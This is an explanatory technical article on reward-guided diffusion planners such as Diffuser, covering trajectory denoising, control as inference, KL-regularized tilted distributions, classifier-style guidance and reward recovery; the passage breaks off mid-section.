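# Diffusion-model planners guided by reward gradients

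## Planning by denoising a trajectory

A diffusion planner is a program that decides what to do by generating a whole plan at once. It starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in small steps, as an image generator does, until they form a plausible sequence of situations and moves. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach with a system named Diffuser.

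The diffusion model in such a planner learns what recorded behaviour looks like, but not how good it was. Diffuser therefore adds a second network that predicts reward, and shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the prediction. Janner and colleagues present this kind of planning as almost the same thing as sampling. But changing a plan to raise a learned score is also a form of optimization, and an older line of planners failed by optimizing against learned models. The main question about these planners is whether reward guidance causes the same problem, and how badly.

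### States, actions and recorded data

At each timestep $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, and the environment's dynamics determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. For a ball in a maze, the state is its position and velocity, and the action is its acceleration. Each step also yields a numerical reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Many authors multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

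A trajectory, written $\tau$, is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of timesteps (the horizon, $T$). A plan is a trajectory that the agent generates before acting. The classical way to make one is trajectory optimization, a search for the actions with the highest return:

$$a^*_{0:T} = \arg\max_{a_{0:T}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t).$$

This search requires $f$, which the agent usually does not know. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent also cannot learn $f$ by trial and error. It has only a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, which may come from a mediocre policy (a rule for choosing actions) or from several policies of very different quality.

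*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the usual benchmark for this setting. It provides recorded datasets, and simulators for testing, for tasks that include moving a ball through a maze (Maze2D), walking a four-legged robot through the same mazes (AntMaze), and making simulated bodies such as Hopper and Walker2d run (locomotion). It rescales returns so that 0 is the return of an agent acting at random and 100 is the return of an expert. Scores can exceed 100 in Maze2D because the "expert" there is only the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and a planner that finds quicker routes can beat it. AntMaze gives a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference scores of 0 and 1 for AntMaze, so a rescaled score is the percentage of test episodes in which the robot reaches the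 goal.

### Optimizing against a learned model

The older approach when $f$ was unknown was to train a neural network on the recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. Chaining these predictions estimates where a sequence of actions would lead, and an ordinary optimizer then searches for the sequence with the best predicted return.

Chaining predictions is one weak point, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and small errors compound. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (Ke, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and a worse one, which comes from the search. The optimizer can try action sequences unlike anything in the data, and the network's predicted returns for these are too low in some cases and too high in others. Since the optimizer keeps whatever has the highest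 predicted return, it selects sequences whose returns are overestimated. The resulting plan does well under the model but fails when the agent carries it out.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called this kind of planning "effectively an adversarial attack" on the agent's own model. An adversarial attack adjusts an input until a network gives a confident wrong answer. In one test, they tried to raise the product rate of a simulated three-valve chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kmol/h. They trained a network on data from the reactor's existing controllers, then optimized the valve settings by gradient through the network. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly, and when they applied it, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

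A better optimizer can produce worse plans. On Half-cheetah, a running task, Boney and colleagues compared Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, with the cross-entropy method, a cruder search that samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. The cross-entropy method earned an average return of about 10,955, while Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Janner and colleagues observe that researchers had responded to this problem by planning with weak optimizers or by borrowing from methods that do not plan at all.

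Newer world models still have this problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM, a released world model, and executed the plan after every round of search. In a task that requires going through a door between two rooms, the plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though the model's predicted cost kept falling. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised the success rate after 30 rounds to only 52%. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved; in the other six, it failed on 8% or less. The bad plans in the two-room task also exploited a flaw in the released data, whose position labels disagreed with the images.

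Janner and colleagues developed Diffuser because, they wrote, plans made by applying a strong optimizer to a learned model "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They proposed moving as much of the planning as possible into the model, so that sampling from it becomes nearly the same as planning.

Boney and colleagues had already developed a similar method, starting from reward optimization. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that cleans up noisy inputs, on the same trajectories as the dynamics model. The difference between the cleaned input and the noisy one is proportional to the gradient of the log-density of the (slightly blurred) data, so it points towards behaviour like that in the training data. Penalizing plans that the network would change a lot made planning with Adam work, with a score of about 12,796 on Half-cheetah. Their planner follows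 the reward gradient and uses a denoiser to keep plans close to the data, whereas a guided diffusion planner adds the reward gradient to a denoising process. Both designs use both kinds of gradient, so the word "sampling" alone doesn't establish how different they are.

### A diffusion model of trajectories

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array with one column per timestep. Each column lists the numbers for the state $s_t$ above those for the action $a_t$, and the columns run from the present on the left to the end of the plan on the right.

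In Maze2D, a state has four numbers and an action has two. Janner and colleagues use a horizon of 384 in the largest maze, so a plan there is a grid of six rows by 384 columns. The model processes this grid much as an image model processes pixels.

A trajectory has two time indices, which are easy to confuse. The planning timestep $t$, a subscript, runs along the plan into the future. The diffusion timestep $i$, a superscript, gives the noise level, from pure noise at $\tau^N$ to a finished trajectory at $\tau^0$. So $s_5^0$ is the fifth state after the start in a finished plan, and $s_5^{10}$ is the same entry with ten denoising steps left. Halfway through denoising, the whole plan is still partly noisy.

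To train the model, one takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, picks a noise level $i$ at random and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, whose recipe Diffuser follows, give the noisy version in a single formula:

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $i$ increases, so the array contains less of the recording and more noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy array $\tau^i$ and the noise level $i$, and is trained to predict the noise $\epsilon$. The training objective, which contains no reward term, is to minimize the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2$.

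Generation runs the other way. From $\tau^i$ the sampler draws a slightly less noisy array out of a Gaussian distribution:

$$p_\theta(\tau^{i-1} \mid \tau^i) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i), \Sigma^i).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the current array with a portion of the predicted noise taken out. If $\beta_i$ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step $i$, and $\alpha_i = 1 - \beta_i$, then

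$$\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right).$$

The covariance $\Sigma^i$ sets how much randomness to add back at each step. It follows a schedule that the designer chooses in advance and does not depend on the trajectory. Each denoising step is one draw from the Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma^i$, and a reward gradient, if used, shifts $\mu$. A Gaussian approximates the reverse step well only if each step removes little noise, so denoising takes multiple steps. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 for images, while Diffuser uses 20 for locomotion.

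Diffuser predicts all the timesteps of a trajectory together, whereas a chained dynamics model predicts them one after another. It does this because a sensible choice now can depend on where the agent has to be later. Its network is a stack of convolutions along the time axis, so in any one denoising step each entry responds mainly to its neighbours. Over many denoising steps, these local adjustments make the whole trajectory consistent. They also let Diffuser combine parts of different training trajectories. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two recorded paths where they crossed.

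This procedure does not use the true dynamics $f$. The model was trained on many transitions that obey $f$, and its samples usually obey it too, but this is not guaranteed. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) shows Diffuser plans in the large maze that run straight through walls.

Many diffusion planners generate only the states and use a separate network, an inverse dynamics model, to work out which action leads from one planned state to the next. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to compare such design choices. On robot tasks with high-dimensional actions, they found that using a separate network worked clearly better than generating the actions along with the states. In Maze2D, the two approaches worked about equally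 well.

### Acting on a plan

A sampled trajectory could begin anywhere in the maze. Diffuser makes it begin where the agent is by using inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture around known pixels. After every denoising step, the program overwrites the trajectory's first state with the state that the agent observes. The neighboring states are still noisy, and the network makes them consistent with the first state over the following steps. To plan a route to a given goal in Maze2D, Diffuser also fixes the last state in the same way.

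In the locomotion tasks, the agent then executes only the first action of the plan, observes the new state, discards the rest of the plan, and plans again from fresh noise. This is called receding-horizon control, or model-predictive control. It limits the effect of a bad prediction about the distant future, because the agent never carries out that part of the plan. In Maze2D, Janner and colleagues skip the replanning and follow one plan to the end.

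Replanning does not reliably stop a planner from exploiting its model. Boney and colleagues found that in the older planners it could make exploitation worse, because each search started from the previous solution and the optimizer in effect spent more iterations on every action. Diffuser normally starts each plan from scratch, which avoids this problem but requires a full run of denoising for every action. To save time, Janner and colleagues tried adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again. On one Walker2d dataset, using a tenth of the usual denoising steps reduced performance only slightly.

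### What the model does without a reward

The diffusion model sampled without a reward signal is the trajectory prior. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, call it a "reward-agnostic prior distribution over trajectories". It assigns high probability to behaviour that was common in the data and low probability to behaviour that was rare, so if clumsy behaviour was common, it mostly produces clumsy plans.

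The trajectory prior imitates its training data. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025), which covers a closely related family of generative models, describes the unguided model as behaviour cloning (plain imitation of recorded actions) that captures the actual distribution of actions, whereas older versions fitted a single Gaussian. Suppose half the recordings go left at a fork in a maze and half go right. A single Gaussian would be centred on the average direction, which leads into the wall. The trajectory prior goes left about half the time and right about half the time, regardless of where the reward is.

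When a planner only imitates its training data, its reward depends on how good the demonstrations are. For one block-stacking task, Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations from a competent planning program. Sampled without guidance, it scored 58.7 on a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, while the better of two conventional offline methods scored 24.4.

The D4RL locomotion data are much less favourable. Fu and colleagues made the "medium" datasets by stopping a policy's training early and recording its behaviour, and the "medium-replay" datasets by keeping everything the policy did while training to that level, including its poor early attempts. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) reports that the recorded Hopper trajectories have an average normalised score of 44 in the medium data and 15 in medium-replay.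 Behaviour cloning scores slightly higher, at 52.9 and 18.1 in Janner and colleagues' comparison, and a trajectory prior on its own should score about the same. Diffuser scored 93.6 on Hopper medium-replay when a return predictor guided the denoising.

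## Writing a reward as a probability of optimality

A diffusion model represents a probability distribution over trajectories, while a return is a number assigned to each trajectory. To combine the two, Janner and colleagues use control as inference, which rewrites each reward as the probability of an event. Planning then means sampling trajectories on the condition that those events happened. The construction comes from Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which brings together several earlier versions of the idea.

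### An invented yes/no variable

For every timestep $t$, the construction adds an optimality variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which equals 1 if the timestep counts as "optimal" and 0 if it does not. Levine sets its probability to the exponential of the reward:

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, a reward of −1 gives about 0.37, and a reward of −3 gives about 0.05. Nothing in the environment corresponds to $\mathcal{O}_t$, and no dataset records it. "Optimal" is used loosely, because a probability of 0.37 does not mean the action has a 37% chance of being the best one available.

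Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula requires rewards of 0 or less, while many tasks have positive rewards. Levine's remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, which works whenever the rewards have an upper limit. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Diffuser's formula is exact only after a shift of this kind. The shift has no effect on the plans, though. If one subtracts a constant $c$ from each of the $T+1$ rewards, the return of every plan falls by the same amount, $(T+1)c$, so the ranking of the plans and the gradient of the return stay as they were. (This relies on all plans having the same length. Otherwise the shift would penalize the longer ones.)

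Levine admits that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary". Its advantage appears when one asks for the probability that every timestep is optimal. For a given trajectory the optimality variables are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

$$p(\mathcal{O} = 1 \mid \tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \exp(r(s_t, a_t)) = \exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right) = \exp(J(\tau)).$$

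Here $\mathcal{O} = 1$ means that all the optimality variables equal 1, and $J(\tau)$ is the return. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives $\log p(\mathcal{O} = 1 \mid \tau) = J(\tau)$, so the log-likelihood of optimality is the return. A discounted return uses $\gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$ in place of $r(s_t, a_t)$.

Up to constants, the exponential is the only continuous function that makes the product depend only on the sum of the rewards. Foffano and colleagues instead use the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which always lies between 0 and 1, because the quantity they use in place of the reward can be positive and may have no upper limit.

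### Conditioning on optimality

The next step is Bayes' rule. Let $p(\tau)$ be the trajectory prior. The distribution of trajectories given that every timestep is optimal is

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O} = 1) = \frac{p(\tau)\, p(\mathcal{O} = 1 \mid \tau)}{p(\mathcal{O} = 1)} = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(\tau) \exp(J(\tau)).$$

The tilted distribution multiplies the prior probability of each plan by the exponential of its return, $\exp(J(\tau))$, and divides by $Z$, the average of $\exp(J(\tau))$ over the prior, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Guided sampling aims to draw from this distribution. Janner and colleagues write that they have "exchanged the reinforcement learning problem for one of *conditional sampling*".

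The reward has not disappeared in this exchange. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the trajectory removes $Z$, which is the same for every plan, and leaves

$$\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O} = 1) = \nabla_\tau \log p(\tau) + \nabla_\tau J(\tau).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which points towards behaviour that is common in the data. The second term is the gradient of the return, which a classical trajectory optimizer would also follow. Only the second term depends on the reward, so the same diffusion model can serve many tasks, and a planner can pursue two rewards at once by adding their gradients. The sum is only approximate for the partly noisy trajectories inside the sampler, so guided samples can differ from the tilted distribution.

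Levine's prior combines the environment's dynamics with a uniform choice of actions. It favours no action sequence, so under deterministic dynamics the probability of a feasible trajectory depends only on its return. Diffuser's prior also reflects the habits of whoever produced the recordings. Levine notes that one can move any preference among actions from the prior into the reward. The same holds for whole trajectories, because $p(\tau)\exp(J(\tau))$ equals $\exp(J(\tau) + \log p(\tau))$, so the prior acts like an additional reward for typical behaviour. A plan that is a thousand times rarer than another under the prior needs about 6.9 more units of return to become equally likely.

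How strongly conditioning on optimality favors high-reward plans depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a task gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, as AntMaze does, and 10% of the plans from the prior reach it. Conditioning makes each successful plan $e \approx 2.7$ times more likely relative to a failed one. This raises the share of successful plans to 23%, so more than three quarters still miss the goal. With a reward of 10 instead of 1, more than 99.9% of the plans would reach it.

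### What the tilted distribution maximizes

Janner and colleagues control this strength with a guidance scale, $\alpha$, which multiplies the gradient of the return at every denoising step. The derivation above has no such factor, so it corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Other values aim at a more general tilted distribution,

$$p_\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z_\alpha}\, p(\tau) \exp(\alpha J(\tau)).$$

Multiplying the return by $\alpha$ is the same as changing the units of the reward. Levine's framework includes this constant as a temperature equal to $1/\alpha$.

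This distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. The problem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from the prior $p$. It is the average of $\log(q(\tau)/p(\tau))$ over trajectories drawn from $q$, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that one can choose any distribution $q$ over trajectories and wants a high expected return, but has to pay a penalty for moving away from the prior:

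$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[J(\tau)] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

To find the best $q$, multiply by $\alpha$, write out the divergence, and substitute $p(\tau)\exp(\alpha J(\tau)) = Z_\alpha\, p_\alpha(\tau)$:

$$\alpha F(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p(\tau)\exp(\alpha J(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right] = \log Z_\alpha - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $q = p_\alpha$. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximizer of $F$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the penalty smaller, so the maximizer moves further from the prior and achieves more return.

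A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the prior produces only three plans, and the better ones are rarer. Plan A has a probability of 70% and a return of −3, Plan B has a probability of 25% and a return of −1, and Plan C has a probability of 5% and a return of 0.

| Guidance scale $\alpha$ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected return | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
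| 0 (prior only) | 70% | 25% | 5% | −2.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 52% | 28% | −1.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2% | 40% | 58% | −0.46 | 1.55 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | −0.03 | 2.80 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the most likely plan is B. C's return is one unit higher, but that does not make up for C being five times rarer under the prior. For this row, $F = -1.11 - 0.62 = -1.73$. Always choosing C would have the highest possible return, but its divergence from the prior is $\log 20 \approx 3.00$, which gives $F = -3.00$. Leaving the prior unchanged gives $F = -2.35$.

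As $\alpha$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the best plan that the prior allows. The extra return a rare plan needs to become as likely as a common one shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, a one-in-a-million plan needs 13.8 more units of return than a plan the prior is nearly certain to produce, but at $\alpha = 10$ it needs only 1.4. A plan with zero prior probability remains impossible at every $\alpha$.

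### When outcomes depend on chance

The proof allows $q$ to be any distribution over trajectories, including one that no policy could produce. This freedom is harmless in a deterministic environment, because the actions determine what happens next. In a random environment, $q$ can change the environment's transition probabilities as well as the agent's actions.

Suppose a safe action always has a return of −1, while a gamble has a return of 0 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble is worse on average, at −2. But the tilted distribution exponentiates the return of each outcome before averaging, so the gamble gets a weight of $0.5 \cdot e^{0} + 0.5 \cdot e^{-4} \approx 0.51$, against $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for the safe action. If the two actions are equally likely under the prior, 58% of the tilted plans contain the gamble, and in nearly all of these its return is 0. When the agent carries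 out the gamble in the real environment, its return is −4 half the time.

Levine calls this behaviour risk-seeking and traces it to an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) similarly explains that conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories in which chance events went the right way. Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy vary, which restores the ordinary expected return, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the problem by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of trajectories and exponentiating each policy's expected return. In the example above, this would give the gamble a probability of 27%.

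This objection has limited force against Diffuser in the usual tests, because Janner and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) confirms that finding the most probable trajectory is a valid way to plan under that assumption. But Diffuser generates states along with actions, and the reward gradient changes both. Even when the true dynamics are deterministic, a learned prior usually leaves some uncertainty about the next state. The tilt then favours the possible next states with the highest return, just as it favours lucky outcomes when the dynamics are stochastic.

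### Sampling or optimization

The same formula therefore describes both a conditional distribution and the solution to a penalized maximization problem. This has led to two interpretations of guided planners. In the first, the planner samples trajectories that are likely given an event, so it is fundamentally different from an optimizer. In the second, the event only restates the reward, so conditioning on it is regularized reward maximization.

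Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for the first account in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They discuss fine-tuning language models, where developers commonly maximize a learned reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The mathematics is the same, with the original model as the prior and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ equal to $1/\alpha$.

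Korbak and colleagues argue that without the KL penalty, the best solution is a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse. The penalty prevents it, in their view because it turns the problem into a Bayesian update of the original model. They add that pure reward maximization degrades language models, while a method that minimizes a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as reward maximization with the penalty. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

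This argument shows that the penalty is essential, but it does not show that reward maximization has stopped. In the KL-regularized case, training minimizes the divergence to the tilted distribution, which contains the reward, and by the proof above this is the same as raising $F$. Collapse also matters less for a planner, which executes one plan at a time and does not need varied output for its own sake. A planner mainly needs the prior to supply plans that the environment allows.

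The Bayesian account has a practical advantage that Korbak and colleagues emphasize. It separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A planner can fail because it has the wrong target, for example when its return predictor is wrong, or because it samples badly from the right target. These failures need different remedies, and a single performance score does not distinguish them.

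The optimality variables, however, add very little to the model. Tolpin describes such variables as "fictitious observations". Levine shows that deleting them and multiplying the prior by $\exp(r)$ directly gives identical results, and he calls the choice between the two models a notational convenience. It is therefore hard to see how the variables could make the difference between sampling and optimizing.

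The resulting "posterior" is not a belief about which action is best, either. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with an example in which one action has an unknown reward, either +2 or −2 with equal probability, another has a known reward of 1, and the rest have slightly less. The unknown action has a 50% chance of being the best. But its expected reward is 0, so the exponential formula gives it a weight of $e^0 = 1$, against about $e^1$ for each of the others. With ten actions and no additional scaling, its probability is about 4%. The paper concerns agents that need to explore, which an offline planner does not do, but the example still shows that a plan's "probability of optimality" should not be read as the chance that the plan is optimal.

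Some planning problems involve a real event. When Diffuser plans a route to a given goal, the prior is multiplied by a factor that is zero for every plan that ends elsewhere, and no reward is involved. Korbak and colleagues give a similar example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The guidance scale has no effect on a yes/no condition, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power $\alpha$. With a reward, the scale strongly affects which plans are likely, and the environment does not determine its value.

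One can still describe the scale in Bayesian terms. Setting $\alpha = 2$ is the same as giving every timestep two independent optimality variables and conditioning on both being 1. In general, a larger scale corresponds to stronger evidence that the plan is good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the KL penalty for language models in this way, with a strong penalty corresponding to a modest update. But a designer who raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 has chosen an objective that gives the return more weight, without receiving any new evidence.

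Work on language-model agents shows how closely sampling and reinforcement learning coincide. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling procedure as a way to simulate reinforcement learning for models whose weights cannot be changed. The procedure runs several trajectories in parallel, and periodically drops some that a learned value function rates poorly and duplicates some that it rates well. As the number of trajectories grows, the result approaches a sample from the tilted distribution, if the value function is accurate. On three sets of tasks (online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game), the procedure beat methods that only changed the prompt. With enough computation, it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that retrains the weights.

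The first account is right that the prior restrains the planner, whereas an unregularized optimizer has no such restraint. At a fixed scale, a plan can become likely only if it is reasonably common in the prior or its return is high enough to compensate. Plans with equal returns also keep their relative frequencies from the prior, so if two routes around an obstacle are equally good, the sampler still produces both.

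The second account correctly describes what happens when the predicted return is wrong. If a learned predictor overestimates a plan's return by $\delta$, it multiplies that plan's weight by $e^{\alpha\delta}$, whether one calls the procedure conditioning or maximization. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that learned reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which language models optimized against them can exploit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that explicit KL penalties produced a higher learned reward for the same divergence from the original model, but no higher true reward. It is therefore more informative to describe a reward-guided planner as a regularized optimizer and to ask how large $\alpha$ is and how accurate the predictor is.

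### Recovering a reward from two diffusion models

If tilting a prior by a reward produces a better distribution, comparing the two distributions should reveal the reward. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\log \frac{p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O} = 1)}{p(\tau)} = J(\tau) - \log Z.$$

Nuti and colleagues turned this into a method. They start with a base diffusion model, trained on ordinary or undirected behaviour, and an expert model, trained on behaviour that is good at some task. A diffusion model does not give the probability of a trajectory directly, but it does supply the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability at a given noise level. Subtracting the base model's score from the expert's should therefore give the gradient of the missing reward. Nuti and colleagues train a network $\rho$ so that its gradient matches this difference, by minimizing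 the average of

$$\left\| \nabla_\tau\, \rho(\tau^i, i) - \left(s_{\text{expert}}(\tau^i, i) - s_{\text{base}}(\tau^i, i)\right) \right\|^2.$$

They call the result a relative reward function, because it describes what the expert model favours in comparison with the base model.

They also prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, exactly one correction to the base model makes it reproduce the expert's entire denoising process. This correction comes from the difference between the two models' outputs. If both models have learned their scores perfectly, the difference is the gradient of a function that is unique up to an additive constant at each noise level. The same freedom to choose a constant allowed Levine to shift the rewards without consequence.

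Because real diffusion models have errors, the difference between two of them may not be the gradient of any function. In that case, Nuti and colleagues look for the gradient closest to that difference on average. This gradient is still unique, but it no longer converts the base model exactly into the expert.

A Maze2D experiment used base models trained on routes between random points and expert models each trained on routes to one fixed goal, with eight goals in each of four mazes. The learned reward, averaged over the trajectories passing through each part of the maze, was highest at the expert's true goal in 78% of cases.

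The method works even if no one has ever written down a reward. Nuti and colleagues also compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version that steers away from inappropriate images. The learned function distinguished the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy and gave low values to hateful and disturbing images. A difference in what any two models tend to produce can therefore be expressed as a reward, which supports the view that the two descriptions are interchangeable. The recovered function therefore also includes every difference between the models, even those unrelated to the task.

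In the locomotion tests, Nuti and colleagues took base models trained on D4RL's medium-replay data and expert models trained on its expert data, then used the learned reward to guide the base models. With exact scores, this would have raised the base models to the level of the experts. In practice, the average score over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d rose from 27.8 to 32.4, far short of an expert's 100, and most of the gain came from Walker2d. Guiding the base models with a network trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones left the average almost unchanged at 27.8. The learned reward also improved a stronger base model that had not been used in its training, raising the average from 71.4 to 78.8.

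## Training a return predictor and steering with its gradient

To sample from the tilted distribution, a planner needs the gradient of the return with respect to every number in the trajectory. Recordings give the reward at each step, which is enough to compute the return but not its gradient. They do not show, for example, how the return would have changed if the robot had leaned slightly further forward at step 12. Diffuser therefore learns to predict the return and uses the predictor's gradient to guide sampling.

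### Training the guide

The trajectory prior, which receives no rewards, and the guide train separately on the same recordings. To train the guide $J_\phi$, one takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, adds up its discounted return $R$, and makes a noisy copy $\tau^i$ in the same way as for the prior. The guide receives the noisy copy and the noise level, and training reduces the average of

$$\left(J_\phi(\tau^i, i) - R\right)^2.$$

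The network receives only the noisy recording but is trained to predict the return of the clean one. For locomotion, Janner and colleagues use plans of 32 steps and a discount factor of 0.997, and they found that performance depended little on the discount for values above 0.99. Their guide has the structure of the first half of the diffusion network, with a final layer that outputs a single number.

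The guide has to handle noisy inputs because the planner uses its gradient from the first denoising step, when the array is almost entirely random. A network trained only on clean trajectories would never have received such an input, so its gradient there could point in any direction.

Training on noisy copies also makes the guide cautious when there is little to go on. Near pure noise, the array contains almost no information about how the episode went, so the best prediction is close to an average return and the gradient is small. As the noise clears, the guide can tell a stumble from a stride, and its gradient becomes more informative. (The gradient is still inexact, because squared error teaches the guide an average return, while the tilted distribution requires an average of exponentiated returns.)

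DI-engine's *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, a version of Diffuser in a general reinforcement learning library, uses the same squared-error loss. It also writes the clean first state back into the array after adding noise. The planner does the same at every denoising step, so the guide trains on the kind of input it will later receive.

### From image classifiers to returns

The technique comes from image generation. Suppose a diffusion model produces pictures of all kinds and a user wants a picture of a dog. An image classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that picture $x$ has label $y$. The gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ gives the change to each pixel that would make the classifier more confident in the label "dog". Adding this gradient during denoising steers the model toward pictures of dogs without retraining it.

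*Guidance* (2022), an explanatory essay on this method, traces the idea to earlier papers by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. It credits Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 work on image synthesis with showing how much classifier guidance can improve the images. The classifier has to handle noisy images for the same reason that Diffuser's guide has to handle noisy trajectories.

Diffuser replaces the label "dog" with the event $\mathcal{O} = 1$, and the classifier's log-probability with the predicted return. The algebra is the same, but a log-probability cannot exceed 0, and its gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. A predicted return normally has no upper limit, so if it keeps rising in some direction, its gradient keeps moving the plan that way, and only the prior limits how far the plan goes.

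### One guided denoising step

An unguided step draws the next array from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma^i$. Conditioning on optimality multiplies this density by the exponential of the return. Near $\mu$, one can approximate the return by a straight line with slope $g = \nabla J_\phi(\mu)$. For a single entry $x$ of the array, with variance $\Sigma$, the log-density then becomes

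$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\Sigma} + g\,(x-\mu) = -\frac{\left(x-(\mu+\Sigma g)\right)^2}{2\Sigma} + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is another Gaussian with the same variance, but its mean has moved by $\Sigma g$. This is where the covariance in the guidance formula comes from. When the sampler has a lot of freedom at a step, a given slope moves the plan a long way, and when it has little freedom the plan hardly moves. Including the guidance scale $\alpha$, the guided step is

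$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu + \alpha\, \Sigma^i\, \nabla J_\phi(\mu),\ \Sigma^i\right).$$

The complete planning algorithm of Janner and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill the array with random numbers.
2. Use the diffusion model to compute the mean $\mu$ of the next denoising step.
3. Compute the guide's gradient at $\mu$, multiply it by $\alpha\Sigma^i$, and add the result to $\mu$.
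4. Draw the slightly less noisy array from the Gaussian with this new mean.
5. Overwrite the first state of the array with the observed state.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left, execute the plan's first action, and start again.

Suppose one entry of the array is the robot's planned forward speed at step 10, in normalized units. The diffusion model gives it a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, the guide's gradient for this entry is 3, and $\alpha = 1$. The push is $1 \times 0.04 \times 3 = 0.12$, so the new mean is 0.52. The standard deviation is 0.2, so about two thirds of the draws fall between 0.32 and 0.72. The guide makes a higher speed more likely, but the outcome is still mostly random.

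The variance shrinks as denoising proceeds. Keeping the mean and the gradient fixed shows what this does to the push:

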